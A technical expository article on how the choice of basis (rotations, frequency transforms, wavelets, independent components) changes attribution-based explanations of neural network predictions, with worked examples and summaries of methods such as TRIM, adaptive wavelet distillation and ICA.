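# Learning Disentangled or Independent Bases for Explaining a Neural Network's Decisions

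## Why the choice of basis changes an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, into an output, such as a score for the class "dog". To explain a single output, researchers often compute an attribution, which scores each of a set of quantities by how much it contributed. These quantities are usually the network's inputs, meaning pixels for an image and columns for a table. But one can equally well divide the output among directions in a hidden layer, or among factors such as an object's colour and size. An explanation's basis is the set of coordinates, directions or subspaces it uses. A number of methods now learn a basis instead of using the one the data came in. Because of the way attribution works, these methods need constraints, such as requiring the learned factors to be independent,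 sparse or relevant to the prediction.

### How attribution methods divide an output

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that practitioners debug linear models by looking at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. A network has no fixed coefficients, and the obvious substitute, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, fails wherever the function is flat. Their example is a one-variable function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the product is zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output.

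The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this by comparing outputs directly. Let F(S) be the payoff that a subset S of d players can obtain. Player i receives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave i out. The weights make this the average amount that player i adds on joining, over every order in which the players could arrive. In a three-player game that Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through, player 1 adds 7 in four of the six orders and 2 in the other two, for a share of 32/6. The other shares are 50/6 and 68/6, and the three add up to 25, the payoff of the full team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into SHAP, a widely used explanation tool in which the features are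 the players and F(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. An absent feature still has to take some value. The simplest solution is a baseline, a reference input x′ such as a black image or the average of the data.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

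IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. On the function that goes flat, the method assigns x the full attribution of 1, because the path crosses the region where the function is still rising.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose neuron j has activation aⱼ and feeds neuron k through weight wⱼₖ, and neuron k has relevance Rₖ. The basic rule is

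Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (bₖ + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ)] Rₖ,

with bₖ the bias of neuron k, a constant added to its weighted inputs. Relevance flows back in proportion to what each input supplied. If two inputs supply 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8 and no bias, they receive 6 and 2. The whole computation costs about one forward and one backward pass, and it leaves a score at every hidden neuron along the way, which makes LRP convenient for explanations that use a hidden layer's coordinates.

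All three methods aim for conservation, also called completeness or efficiency, which means that the attributions add up to the output being explained or to its difference from the baseline. Shapley values have this property because the amounts that successive players add sum to the total in any order. For Integrated Gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Whether it holds for LRP depends on the network, because most LRP rules conserve relevance at each layer only when there are no biases (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*). If the neuron in the example above had a bias of 1, its inputs would receive 4.8 and 1.6, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1.6.

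Methods that conserve the same total can still divide it differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns everything to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Changing the baseline can also change the division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each input from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ from the baseline (1, 0). The survey traces most such disagreements to five choices: how to define a feature's absence, the reference, the path, the perturbations, and the conservation rule. The choice of which features to divide the output among can matter as much as any of these.

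### One prediction in two bases

Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their arm span, both in standard deviations from the average. The input (2, 2) is a tall person with long arms, and the baseline (0, 0) is the average person. Since f is linear and has no bias, the three methods all attribute to each feature its coefficient times its value, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also treats as the natural attribution for a linear model. Height contributes 6 and arm span −4.

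Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees (reflections count as rotations here):

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The coordinate u measures overall size, and v measures how much height exceeds arm span. Substituting x₁ = (u + v)/√2 and x₂ = (u − v)/√2 gives f = (u + 5v)/√2. At this input, u = 2√2 and v = 0, so u contributes 2 to f and v contributes 0.

Both pairs sum to 2, and both are valid explanations of the same function. In the original coordinates, the prediction looks like the result of two large opposing effects, while in the rotated ones it looks like a modest effect of size and no effect of proportions, because this person's proportions are average. Conservation cannot decide between them, because it excludes almost nothing. If the input is written as the sum of any two non-parallel vectors p and q, and those are used as the axes, the contributions are f(p) and f(q). A suitable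 p yields any pair of numbers that adds up to 2, including 1,000 and −998. Choosing between bases therefore requires another criterion.

Changing the basis alters Integrated Gradients scores when it mixes the coordinates, but not when it only changes their units. If height is measured in inches instead of centimetres, the difference xᵢ − xᵢ′ shrinks by some factor, the derivative grows by the same factor, and the score stays the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) includes this property, called affine scale invariance, among the axioms it uses to uniquely identify the method. A rotation mixes the coordinates. It preserves the straight line from baseline to input and the total change in f along it, but that total is a sum of one term per axis, and the terms depend on where the axes point.

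For nonlinear functions, the choice of basis can determine whether there is an interaction whose credit must be divided between features. Consider the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline. x₁ and x₂ receive ½ each because neither has any effect without the other. In the rotated coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the same function is (u² − v²)/2, a sum of one term in u and one in v. There is no interaction to divide, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 1 to u and 0 to v.

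The effect also occurs outside toy functions. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and changed only how they represented age, sorting it into 12 equal-width intervals and using the median age within each. For one individual, the SHAP weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. They warn that a lender could use this to hide age discrimination. A later controlled comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), found that sorting features into bins flipped the predicted class in only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of cases but materially changed the SHAP attribution in a large majority. However, the rankings of features barely changed, which is somewhat at odds with the drops in rank that Hwang and colleagues report. Binning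 also isolates the effect of representation less cleanly than a rotation does, because it discards information and slightly alters the classifier's input.

### Correlation, independence and mutual information

The most common argument for preferring one basis to another is based on the data, which the example has not used so far. Suppose that height and arm span each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations; it runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. With these numbers, u has variance 1.8, v has variance 0.2, and their correlation is zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for orthogonal, uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, would return u and v.

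Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. For example, if x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y = x², their covariance is the average of x³, which is zero by symmetry, yet x determines y completely. Independence is a stronger condition. It requires that knowing one variable does not change the distribution of the other, which means the joint density factorises as p(x, y) = p(x)p(y).

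Mutual information measures how far two variables are from meeting that requirement. Write H for entropy, the average of −ln p, which quantifies uncertainty. Then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8 and 1.96 nats at ρ = 0.99. For x and x² it is infinite, since x fixes y to as many decimal places as one likes.

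Zero correlation implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, so if height and arm span are jointly Gaussian, the rotation reduces the mutual information from 0.51 nats to zero. For other distributions, some mutual information may remain. For example, if tall people varied more in their proportions than people of average size, u and v could be uncorrelated while u still carried information about the spread of v.

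With more than two variables, checking pairs is insufficient. Toss two fair coins and let a third variable be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three are independent, yet any two determine the third. Total correlation captures this. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy,

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, X_d),

and for the coins it equals ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although every pairwise mutual information is zero. For two variables, total correlation and mutual information coincide. (Estimating either from a finite sample is a problem of its own.)

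### The case for independent factors

An attribution method compares an output with the outputs for altered inputs, and the basis determines how the inputs are altered. In the original coordinates, the Shapley computation at (2, 2) evaluates f at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The point (2, 0) represents a very tall person with an average arm span. If the data are Gaussian with correlation 0.8, people two standard deviations above average in height have an expected arm span of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a span of 0 is 2.7 standard deviations too low. The density of the data at (2, 0) is about 1/28 of the density at (2, 2), even though (2, 0) is closer to the average. At a correlation of 0.99, the arm span would be 14 standard deviations too low.

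Combining values from an input and a baseline is harmless for a linear formula, but it can distort explanations of a network, because training constrains a network's behaviour only where there are data. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that unfamiliar combinations could produce artefacts. Sarpong and Commey describe a later attack that exploited this weakness, in which Slack and colleagues trained models to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, generate. The resulting explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

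If two coordinates u and v are independent, the data has density p(u)p(v), so any plausible value of u can occur with any plausible value of v. Changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed therefore gives an input that could occur naturally. This is the main reason to want independent coordinates, but it depends on the underlying factors being able to vary separately.

When features are mutually independent, two competing definitions of an absent feature also coincide. The interventional definition replaces the absent feature with a reference value or a random draw and leaves the others alone. The conditional definition averages the output over the values that the absent feature tends to take, given the features that are present. In the example, the interventional contributions are 6 and −4. For Gaussian data, the conditional contributions are 6 − 5ρ and 5ρ − 4, which are 2 and 0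 at ρ = 0.8. These match the contributions of u and v only because of the numbers chosen. Researchers have argued over which definition is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional definition because the conditional one confuses association with causation, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional one for risk management because it keeps to realistic inputs. In the u and v coordinates, both definitions give 2 and 0.

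The rotated coordinates also make it easier to explain how f varies across a population. The variance of f is 3.4. In the original coordinates, this is the sum of 9 for height, 4 for arm span and −9.6 for their covariance, and it is unclear how to divide the covariance term between the two. In the rotated coordinates, it is 0.9 for u plus 2.5 for v, with no covariance term. Proportion contributed nothing to the prediction for the person at (2, 2) but accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance across people, so an attribution for one input does not show how important a factor is in general.

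Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) build a method on this accounting in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. They map correlated features to independent coordinates, compute importance there, and then carry the scores back to the original features. In the linear Gaussian case, the result reduces to Genizi's 1993 decomposition. In the example, the two decorrelated coordinates score 3.2 and 0.2, and the method then assigns 2.6 to height and 0.8 to arm span. They say the method is meant for interpretation. Someone deciding which measurements to pay for should treat shared information as redundant and use a different score.

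Genizi's coordinates are not u and v, though, and this is the weak point in the argument for independence. A height together with the part of arm span that height fails to predict, x₂ − 0.8x₁, makes yet another independent pair:

| Coordinates | Independent, if the data are Gaussian? | Contributions at (2, 2) | Division of the variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | no | 6 and −4 | 9 + 4 − 9.6 |
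| u and v | yes | 2 and 0 | 0.9 + 2.5 |
| Genizi's decorrelated pair | yes | 2.67 and −0.67 | 3.2 + 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ − 0.8x₁ | yes | 2.8 and −0.8 | 1.96 + 1.44 |

Independence rules out the first row and leaves the others standing. Picking out the factors that generated the data takes further assumptions.

### Independent, orthogonal, sparse and disentangled

Papers on learned bases use these four words freely and sometimes interchangeably, but they describe different things.

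Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which one can check without data. The axes for height and arm span are orthogonal even though the two variables are strongly dependent. The directions that define x₁ and x₂ − 0.8x₁ are not orthogonal, but in the Gaussian case these variables are independent. The pair u and v has orthogonal directions and is also independent in that case, and it is the only such pair here, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. An orthogonal change of coordinates is useful in practice because it preserves lengths and angles and is trivial to undo, so one can insert it into a trained network, together with its inverse, without altering any output.

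In a sparse representation, only a few coordinates are nonzero for any given input. Neither u nor v is sparse, since almost everyone differs a little from average size and average proportions. Sparse coordinates aren't necessarily independent either. Three coordinates that indicate whether an object is red, green or blue are sparse because only one is active at a time. This also makes them dependent, since the other two must be zero whenever the red one is active.

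A representation is disentangled when each learned factor corresponds to one true factor, meaning one of the quantities that generated the data. Anyone with the data can test for independence or sparsity, at least approximately, but testing directly for disentanglement requires knowing the true factors. Disentanglement also does not imply independence. In photographs where camels mostly stand on sand, one coordinate for the animal and one for the background would be disentangled but dependent. No pair of independent coordinates could match these two factors one to one, because re-expressing each of two dependent variables separately, without losing information, leaves them dependent. Independence does not imply disentanglement either, since at most one of the three independent pairs in the table can match the true factors.

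The literature uses "disentangled" more loosely than this. Du and colleagues call the map that produces a representation with independent coordinates "disentangling", without claiming that the coordinates are true factors. Chormai and colleagues apply the word to explanations, meaning that they have separated one heatmap for the class "basketball" into parts for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

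## Rewriting a trained network in new coordinates

The height and arm-span model was simple enough to rewrite by hand. A trained network is not, but one can still express it in new coordinates without changing any of its weights. Let T be an invertible map that turns an input x into coordinates s = T(x), such as the rotation from (x₁, x₂) to (u, v), and define

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s)), or f′ = f∘T⁻¹ for short.

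The new function f′ converts s back into an ordinary input and runs the original network on it. Since T⁻¹(T(x)) = x, the output is the same as before and only the arguments have changed. Any attribution method that works on f therefore works on f′, and gives a score to each coordinate of s. Conservation also carries over, because f′(s) − f′(s′) = f(x) − f(x′) when s′ = T(x′). *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) calls this approach TRIM, for "transformation importance".

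The extra computation is often trivial. Suppose T⁻¹ is a matrix with columns d₁, d₂, …, so that x is the sum of the sᵢdᵢ. By the chain rule, the derivative of f′ with respect to sᵢ is the slope of f in the direction dᵢ. In the example, f has gradient (3, −2) and v has direction (1, −1)/√2, so the slope is 5/√2, which is the coefficient of v found earlier. A linear T also maps the straight path of Integrated Gradients to a straight path, so we can compute the gradients along it once and reuse them for any linear basis. With a nonlinear T, the path bends, and we have to evaluate the network at new points.

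The Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, needs one adjustment because its coordinates are complex numbers. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) treats the real and imaginary parts as separate real coordinates and adds their scores, which preserves conservation. The paper shows the benefit of using frequencies on a small network built by hand to distinguish oscillations of about 1 Hz from those of about 4 Hz. When Integrated Gradients is applied to time points, it highlights moments at regular intervals, which is hard to interpret. When applied to frequencies, it assigns the output to the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other, which matches how the network works.

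### Residuals and hidden layers

Many useful maps are not exactly invertible. A topic model, for instance, summarises a document as a mixture of a few topics, and nobody can recover the exact word counts from the mixture. In such cases T⁻¹ stands for an approximate reconstruction, and the residual r = x − T⁻¹(s) is what it misses. The remedy is to hold r fixed and add it back:

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s) + r).

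*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) explains why gradient-based methods need the residual. Without it, they would take the gradient at the reconstruction, which may be unlike anything in the training data, instead of at x.

Suppose we explain the prediction for a person at (3, 1) using only the size coordinate u from the earlier example. The reconstruction from u alone is (2, 2), where f is 2, but the actual prediction is 7. Adding back the residual, (1, −1), restores the output to 7. Setting u to zero then lowers the output to 5, so u contributes 2 and the residual contributes 5. The explanation should therefore list the residual's contribution as well, since the retained coordinate alone leaves out most of this prediction. Inputs made by changing s while holding the residual fixed may still be unrealistic, because the residual comes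 from one particular x and may not fit other values of s.

The same construction works inside a network. A network can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where a = h(x) is the vector of activations that a hidden layer produces. Inserting T and then T⁻¹ between h and g leaves the output unchanged, but the network now computes s = T(a) along the way, so the output can be attributed to s. If T is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix U, its inverse is multiplication by the transpose Uᵀ, and a following layer that computes Wa + b can compute (WUᵀ)s + b instead, with the same result. When T is inexact, r has to bypass the inserted pair and rejoin the activation afterwards.

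Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one more backward step, through the inserted T⁻¹. For the person at (2, 2), v is zero, so height and arm span come entirely from u, which receives the sum of their scores, 6 − 4 = 2, as before. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) uses this method at the input, with closed-form rules for propagating relevance through a Fourier transform. Chormai and colleagues apply it to hidden layers, with an orthogonal matrix fitted to relevance. Other researchers use the decoder of a generative model as T⁻¹ to compute Shapley values for latent features.

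### TRIM on a cosmology network

TRIM also includes a mask M, which selects the coordinates to score. The full definition is

TRIM(s) = attr(f′; s), with s = M ⊙ T(x),

where attr is any attribution method and ⊙ multiplies element by element. If T is the Fourier transform of an image, M might be 1 for a band of frequencies and 0 elsewhere. T⁻¹(s) is then a version of the image that contains only that band, and the score measures how much the band contributes to the prediction.

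Singh and colleagues mostly use contextual decomposition for attribution, which splits every value in the network into β, the part due to the selected features, and γ, the rest. A linear layer multiplies each part by the weights and divides the bias between them in proportion to the sizes of the two products. At a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, β becomes ReLU(β), and γ becomes the actual output minus ReLU(β). β and γ always add up to the output, but the scores of several bands may not add up to it. If one band supplies 3 to a ReLU and another supplies −2, the output is 1, but the bands score 3 and 0.

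Their main application is a network that estimates Ω_m, the total matter density of the universe, from maps of how mass is distributed across the sky. Astronomers usually infer such maps from the way mass bends the light of distant galaxies, but these maps were simulated, so the cosmologists wanted to know whether the network relied on physics or on artefacts of the simulation. The team trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 100,000 maps covering ten settings of the cosmological parameters. It explained 92 per cent of the variance in Ω_m on 10,000 test maps (R² = 0.92).

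They then scored the importance of different frequency bands, using the multipole ℓ, where a larger ℓ means finer detail. Importance peaked near ℓ = 10⁴ and declined at higher frequencies. They point out that a sensible model should rely mostly on intermediate scales, because sample variance dominates the coarsest scales and the simulations lose power at the finest. The peak was also stronger for maps with a higher Ω_m, and the scales near it seem to correspond to galaxy clusters, which are very sensitive to Ω_m. These results are encouraging, but they are only a plausibility check, since nobody knows which frequencies the network should have used.

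The researchers tested the attribution methods on simulated data where the important frequency was known. The inputs were independent standard normal values, and the label indicated whether one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. The researchers trained a three-layer network on this task, then checked whether each method, applied through TRIM, ranked the chosen frequency first. Over 500 simulated datasets, contextual decomposition failed in 0.4 per cent of cases, DeepLift (which compares activations with those for a reference input) in 3.6 per cent, SHAP in 4.0 per cent and Integrated Gradients in 4.2 per cent.

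The experiment compares attribution methods but does not test the choice of basis, because the researchers supplied the correct one. A search for independent coordinates could not have identified the frequency basis from the data, because independent normal variables of equal variance stay independent under every rotation.

T can also be a less physical transformation, such as a topic model. Singh and colleagues trained a fake-news classifier on word counts, reaching a test accuracy of 94.8 per cent, and attributed its predictions to topics. The topic that contributed most to the label "fake" included the words "clinton" and "emails". There are far fewer topics than words, but this T had already been fitted to a collection of text. The 2020 paper proposes going further by giving T adjustable parameters and training them to make the representation sparse or disentangled, but it does not test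 this.

### Learning a wavelet from a network

*Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (Ha, Singh and colleagues, 2021) carries out the sparse version of this idea. A wavelet transform describes a signal by its content at different scales and positions. It uses two short lists of weights, a lowpass filter h that averages neighbouring values and a highpass filter g that takes differences between them. Each level applies both filters, keeps every second result, and repeats the process on the averages. The simplest case, the Haar wavelet, has h = (1, 1)/√2 and g = (1, −1)/√2. Applied to the pair (x₁, x₂), it returns u and v, so the earlier rotation of height and arm span is a small wavelet transform.

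Adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD) starts from a known wavelet and adjusts its filters to minimise

(1/m) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + (1/m) Σ W(h, g, xᵢ; λ) + γ Σ ‖TRIM(Ψxᵢ)‖₁.

Here m is the number of signals, Ψ is the transform that the filters define, x̂ᵢ is the signal rebuilt from its coefficients, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. W combines a sparsity penalty with the conditions for a valid orthogonal wavelet:

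| Part of the loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² | an invertible transform |
| (Σ hₙ − √2)² | a valid averaging filter |
| (Σ gₙ)² | differences that are zero for a constant signal |
| (‖h‖² − 1)² | a fixed scale for the filter |
| squared magnitudes of h's Fourier transform at w and w + π adding up to 2 | no frequency lost between the two filters |
| Σₖ (Σₙ hₙhₙ₋₂ₖ − 1ₖ₌₀)² | copies of h shifted by two places being orthogonal |
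| λ‖Ψxᵢ‖₁ | few large coefficients |
| γ‖TRIM(Ψxᵢ)‖₁ | few coefficients with a large effect on the output |

The symbol 1ₖ₌₀ equals 1 when k is zero and 0 otherwise. The method learns only the lowpass filter h, since the highpass filter follows from it through gₙ = (−1)ⁿ h_{N−1−n}, where N is the filter's length. The validity terms are penalties, not strict constraints, but Ha and colleagues report that they stay very close to zero if training starts from a known wavelet and γ is not too large.

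The last row of the table involves the network, since AWD measures attribution by the gradient of the output with respect to each coefficient. For the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, the absolute gradients add up to 5 in the original coordinates and about 4.2 in u and v. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the gradient's length, which is √13, or about 3.6. The sum reaches this minimum when one axis points along the gradient, so that the function depends only on that coordinate. Fixing the scale also prevents the method from shrinking this penalty by changing units, since doubling every coefficient would halve every gradient.

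In their first test, Ha and colleagues used signals of 64 random normal values. The response depended on three coefficients of a standard wavelet, Daubechies 5 (DB5), plus a little noise. A three-layer network learned the task with an R² above 0.99. Starting from a noisy DB5 or from two other wavelets, Symlet 5 and Coiflet 2, AWD recovered a filter close to the true one. However, recovery from Symlet 5 succeeded only for large λ, and from Coiflet 2 only for small λ. Ha and colleagues chose λ and γ to minimise the distance to the true wavelet, so the experiment shows that the network contains the information needed to recover that wavelet, but not that a user could extract it without already knowing the wavelet.

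With real data they chose the settings by predictive performance instead. The cell-biology task was to predict the signal of one protein, auxilin, from how the brightness of another, clathrin, changes over time as a cell takes in material from outside. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads sequences step by step, on 2,936 recordings of 40 values each and tested it on 1,005. They then fitted a linear model to the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales. With DB5 wavelets, the linear model had an R² of 0.197, compared with 0.237 for the LSTM. With the learned wavelet, it outperformed the LSTM by about 10 per cent and ran more than 200 times faster. The proportion of coefficients with non-negligible size and attribution fell from 0.704 to 0.574. The learned wavelet responds to a slow build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists know of the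 process.

In the cosmology problem, they used the learned filters to count peaks in the mass maps. The error in Ω_m was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the ResNet and 0.0157 for DB5. The proportion of active coefficients fell only from 0.620 to 0.610, so greater sparsity is unlikely to explain the lower error.

AWD performed worse without the interpretation penalty, so the network did contribute something. On the cell-biology task, Singh and colleagues report that R² fell to 0.231, above DB5 but below the LSTM. On the cosmology task, the error rose to 0.0135, worse than the ResNet's. These results make a good case for using AWD to build a small predictive model. They are weaker evidence about the original network, because a model that outperforms its teacher must differ from it somewhere, and its accuracy does not show that the teacher relied on the same features. Different penalties also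 produced very different wavelets from the same LSTM. Training takes a lot of computation, since minimising a gradient penalty requires gradients of gradients, and the experiments took a few days on a large cloud machine.

### Fixed or learned transforms

Much of the recent work on wavelet and frequency explanations keeps T fixed. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) apply gradient methods to the wavelet coefficients of images, sounds and 3D volumes. They evaluate the explanations by adding features in order of importance, which should raise the predicted probability quickly, and by deleting them, which should lower it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their wavelet version of Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.447 and a deletion score of 0.049, while the best scores among four pixel-based methods were 0.364 and 0.113. On audio, however, ordinary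 Integrated Gradients had the larger gap between the two scores, 0.220 against 0.197 for the better wavelet version.

The results of comparisons like these depend partly on the basis itself. Deleting one coarse wavelet coefficient changes a much larger region of an image than deleting one pixel. The same problem affects a result from Kechris and colleagues, who studied a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3 per cent of Fourier features changed its estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3 per cent of time points. A pulse occupies only a few frequencies but spans the whole recording, so deleting frequencies would probably have a larger effect even if both sets of scores were equally accurate.

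Other researchers adapt the mask or the search instead of the transform. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes FLEXtime, which learns a mask over a bank of filters that each pass one range of frequencies. FLEXtime avoids the noisy maps and heavy sampling of an earlier method, FreqRISE, but assumes that the signal's frequency content is constant over time. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes a coarse-to-fine search for billion-pixel images, in which the amount of computation depends on how many regions need closer inspection.

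A fixed basis is useful mainly because its coordinates have a meaning before anyone looks at the network. A score at 1 Hz refers to the same thing in every model, the transform can be inverted exactly, and no penalties need tuning. But the basis may suit the problem poorly. Kechris and colleagues compared bases by how much the prediction changed as they removed the top-ranked features. On a semiconductor wafer dataset, Fourier features scored 0.77 and the cepstrum, which is based on the logarithm of the spectrum, scored 0.24. On an epilepsy dataset the order reversed, with 0.14 for Fourier and 0.80 for the cepstrum. They warn that a bad choice can yield "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading".

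Learning T can improve the match, but the more freedom it has, the less a short explanation proves. An orthogonal transform of 64 values has 2,016 free parameters. That is enough to align one axis with the gradient of any linear model, so that a single coordinate appears to explain everything. AWD avoids this because it learns roughly ten numbers and every coefficient keeps a known scale and position. Anyone who learns a basis should at least compare it with a standard one on held-out data, as Ha and colleagues did with DB5.

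One can also fit T to the data alone, without using the network. For a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues separated brain activity from muscle movement and electrical noise using independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions whose coordinates are as independent as possible. Keeping only the component with the highest attribution changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random component. Both figures come from the same basis, so this comparison tests the attributions more fairly than the comparison between frequencies and time points. It does not test whether the components were truly independent, or whether each one corresponded to a single source in the brain.

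## Measuring and enforcing independence

ICA looks for coordinates that are as independent as possible, so it needs a measure of independence. Mutual information and total correlation are the natural measures, but both depend on probability densities that are unknown in practice. Researchers therefore either optimise something easier to compute, such as correlation or kurtosis, or estimate these measures from samples.

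### Removing correlation

PCA subtracts the mean from each variable, computes the covariance matrix Σ, and factorises it as Σ = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance of the data along each one. The new coordinates are Vᵀx. For height and arm span, these are u and v.

Whitening also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation,

z = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀx,

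so that every coordinate has variance 1 and every covariance is zero. After that, the covariance is no help in choosing a basis. If Q is any orthogonal matrix, the covariance of Qz is QQᵀ, which is again the identity, so all rotations of whitened data are equally uncorrelated. The three independent pairs found earlier for height and arm span become rotations of one another once every coordinate has unit variance.

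PCA gets a unique answer by requiring directions that are orthogonal in the original units, so the answer depends on those units. If we measured height in a unit ten times smaller, its variance would be 100 times larger, and the leading direction would point almost entirely along height.

### ICA as a search for a rotation

ICA assumes that the data are a mixture x = As, where the sources s are independent and A is an unknown invertible matrix. We can give each source a variance of 1, since A can absorb any change of scale. The whitened data and the sources then both have identity covariance, so one must be a rotation of the other. ICA therefore whitens the data and then searches for this rotation.

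The search relies on the fact that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. To undo the mixing, one looks for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian. A simple measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution and positive for one with heavy tails.

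Take two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them variance 1. The average of s⁴ is 1.8, so each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Now mix them at an angle θ, as y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. Expanding the fourth power gives

E[y⁴] = 1.8cos⁴θ + 6cos²θ sin²θ + 1.8sin⁴θ,

and because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, this simplifies to

κ(y) = −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The other coordinate, −s₁sin θ + s₂cos θ, has the same kurtosis. In this example, the mutual information between the two coordinates is exactly tan θ + 2 ln cos θ for angles up to 45 degrees.

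| Sources and angle | Excess kurtosis of each coordinate | Sum of the two entropies (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −1.20 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Uniform, 15° | −1.05 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, 30° | −0.75 | 2.77 | 0.29 |
| Uniform, 45° | −0.60 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian, any angle | 0 | 2.84 | 0 |

The correlation is zero in every row, but kurtosis is furthest from zero at 0°, where the coordinates are the original sources. At 90° the sources swap places. With Gaussian sources, kurtosis is zero at every angle because every rotation gives equally independent coordinates, so no measure of independence could identify the right one. This is why the identifiability theorem for ICA allows at most one Gaussian source.

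Kurtosis ranks the angles correctly here, but it is a poor measure of how much dependence remains. At 15° it has moved only a quarter of the way to its value at 45°, while the mutual information has already reached about two thirds of its maximum. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) makes the same criticism of the approximations popular in ICA, which use kurtosis and similar quantities. The paper describes these approximations as valid only near Gaussian distributions and useful mainly for ranking. Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000, a single value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10 to the average of y⁴.

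### Why a rotation only needs to lower the separate entropies

The table's entropy column suggests a more principled objective, which is to minimize the sum of the variables' separate entropies. An invertible matrix R changes the variables' joint entropy by ln|det R|. The determinant of an orthogonal matrix is 1 or −1, so a rotation leaves joint entropy unchanged. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, so a rotation that reduces the sum reduces total correlation by the same amount. In each uniform row of the table, the mutual information is the sum minus 2.48, the joint entropy of the sources.

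This also works without whitening, as it did in the rotation from height and arm span to u and v. The parts can also have more than one dimension. If a rotation divides a hidden layer into subspaces, lowering the sum of the subspaces' entropies lowers the total correlation between them.

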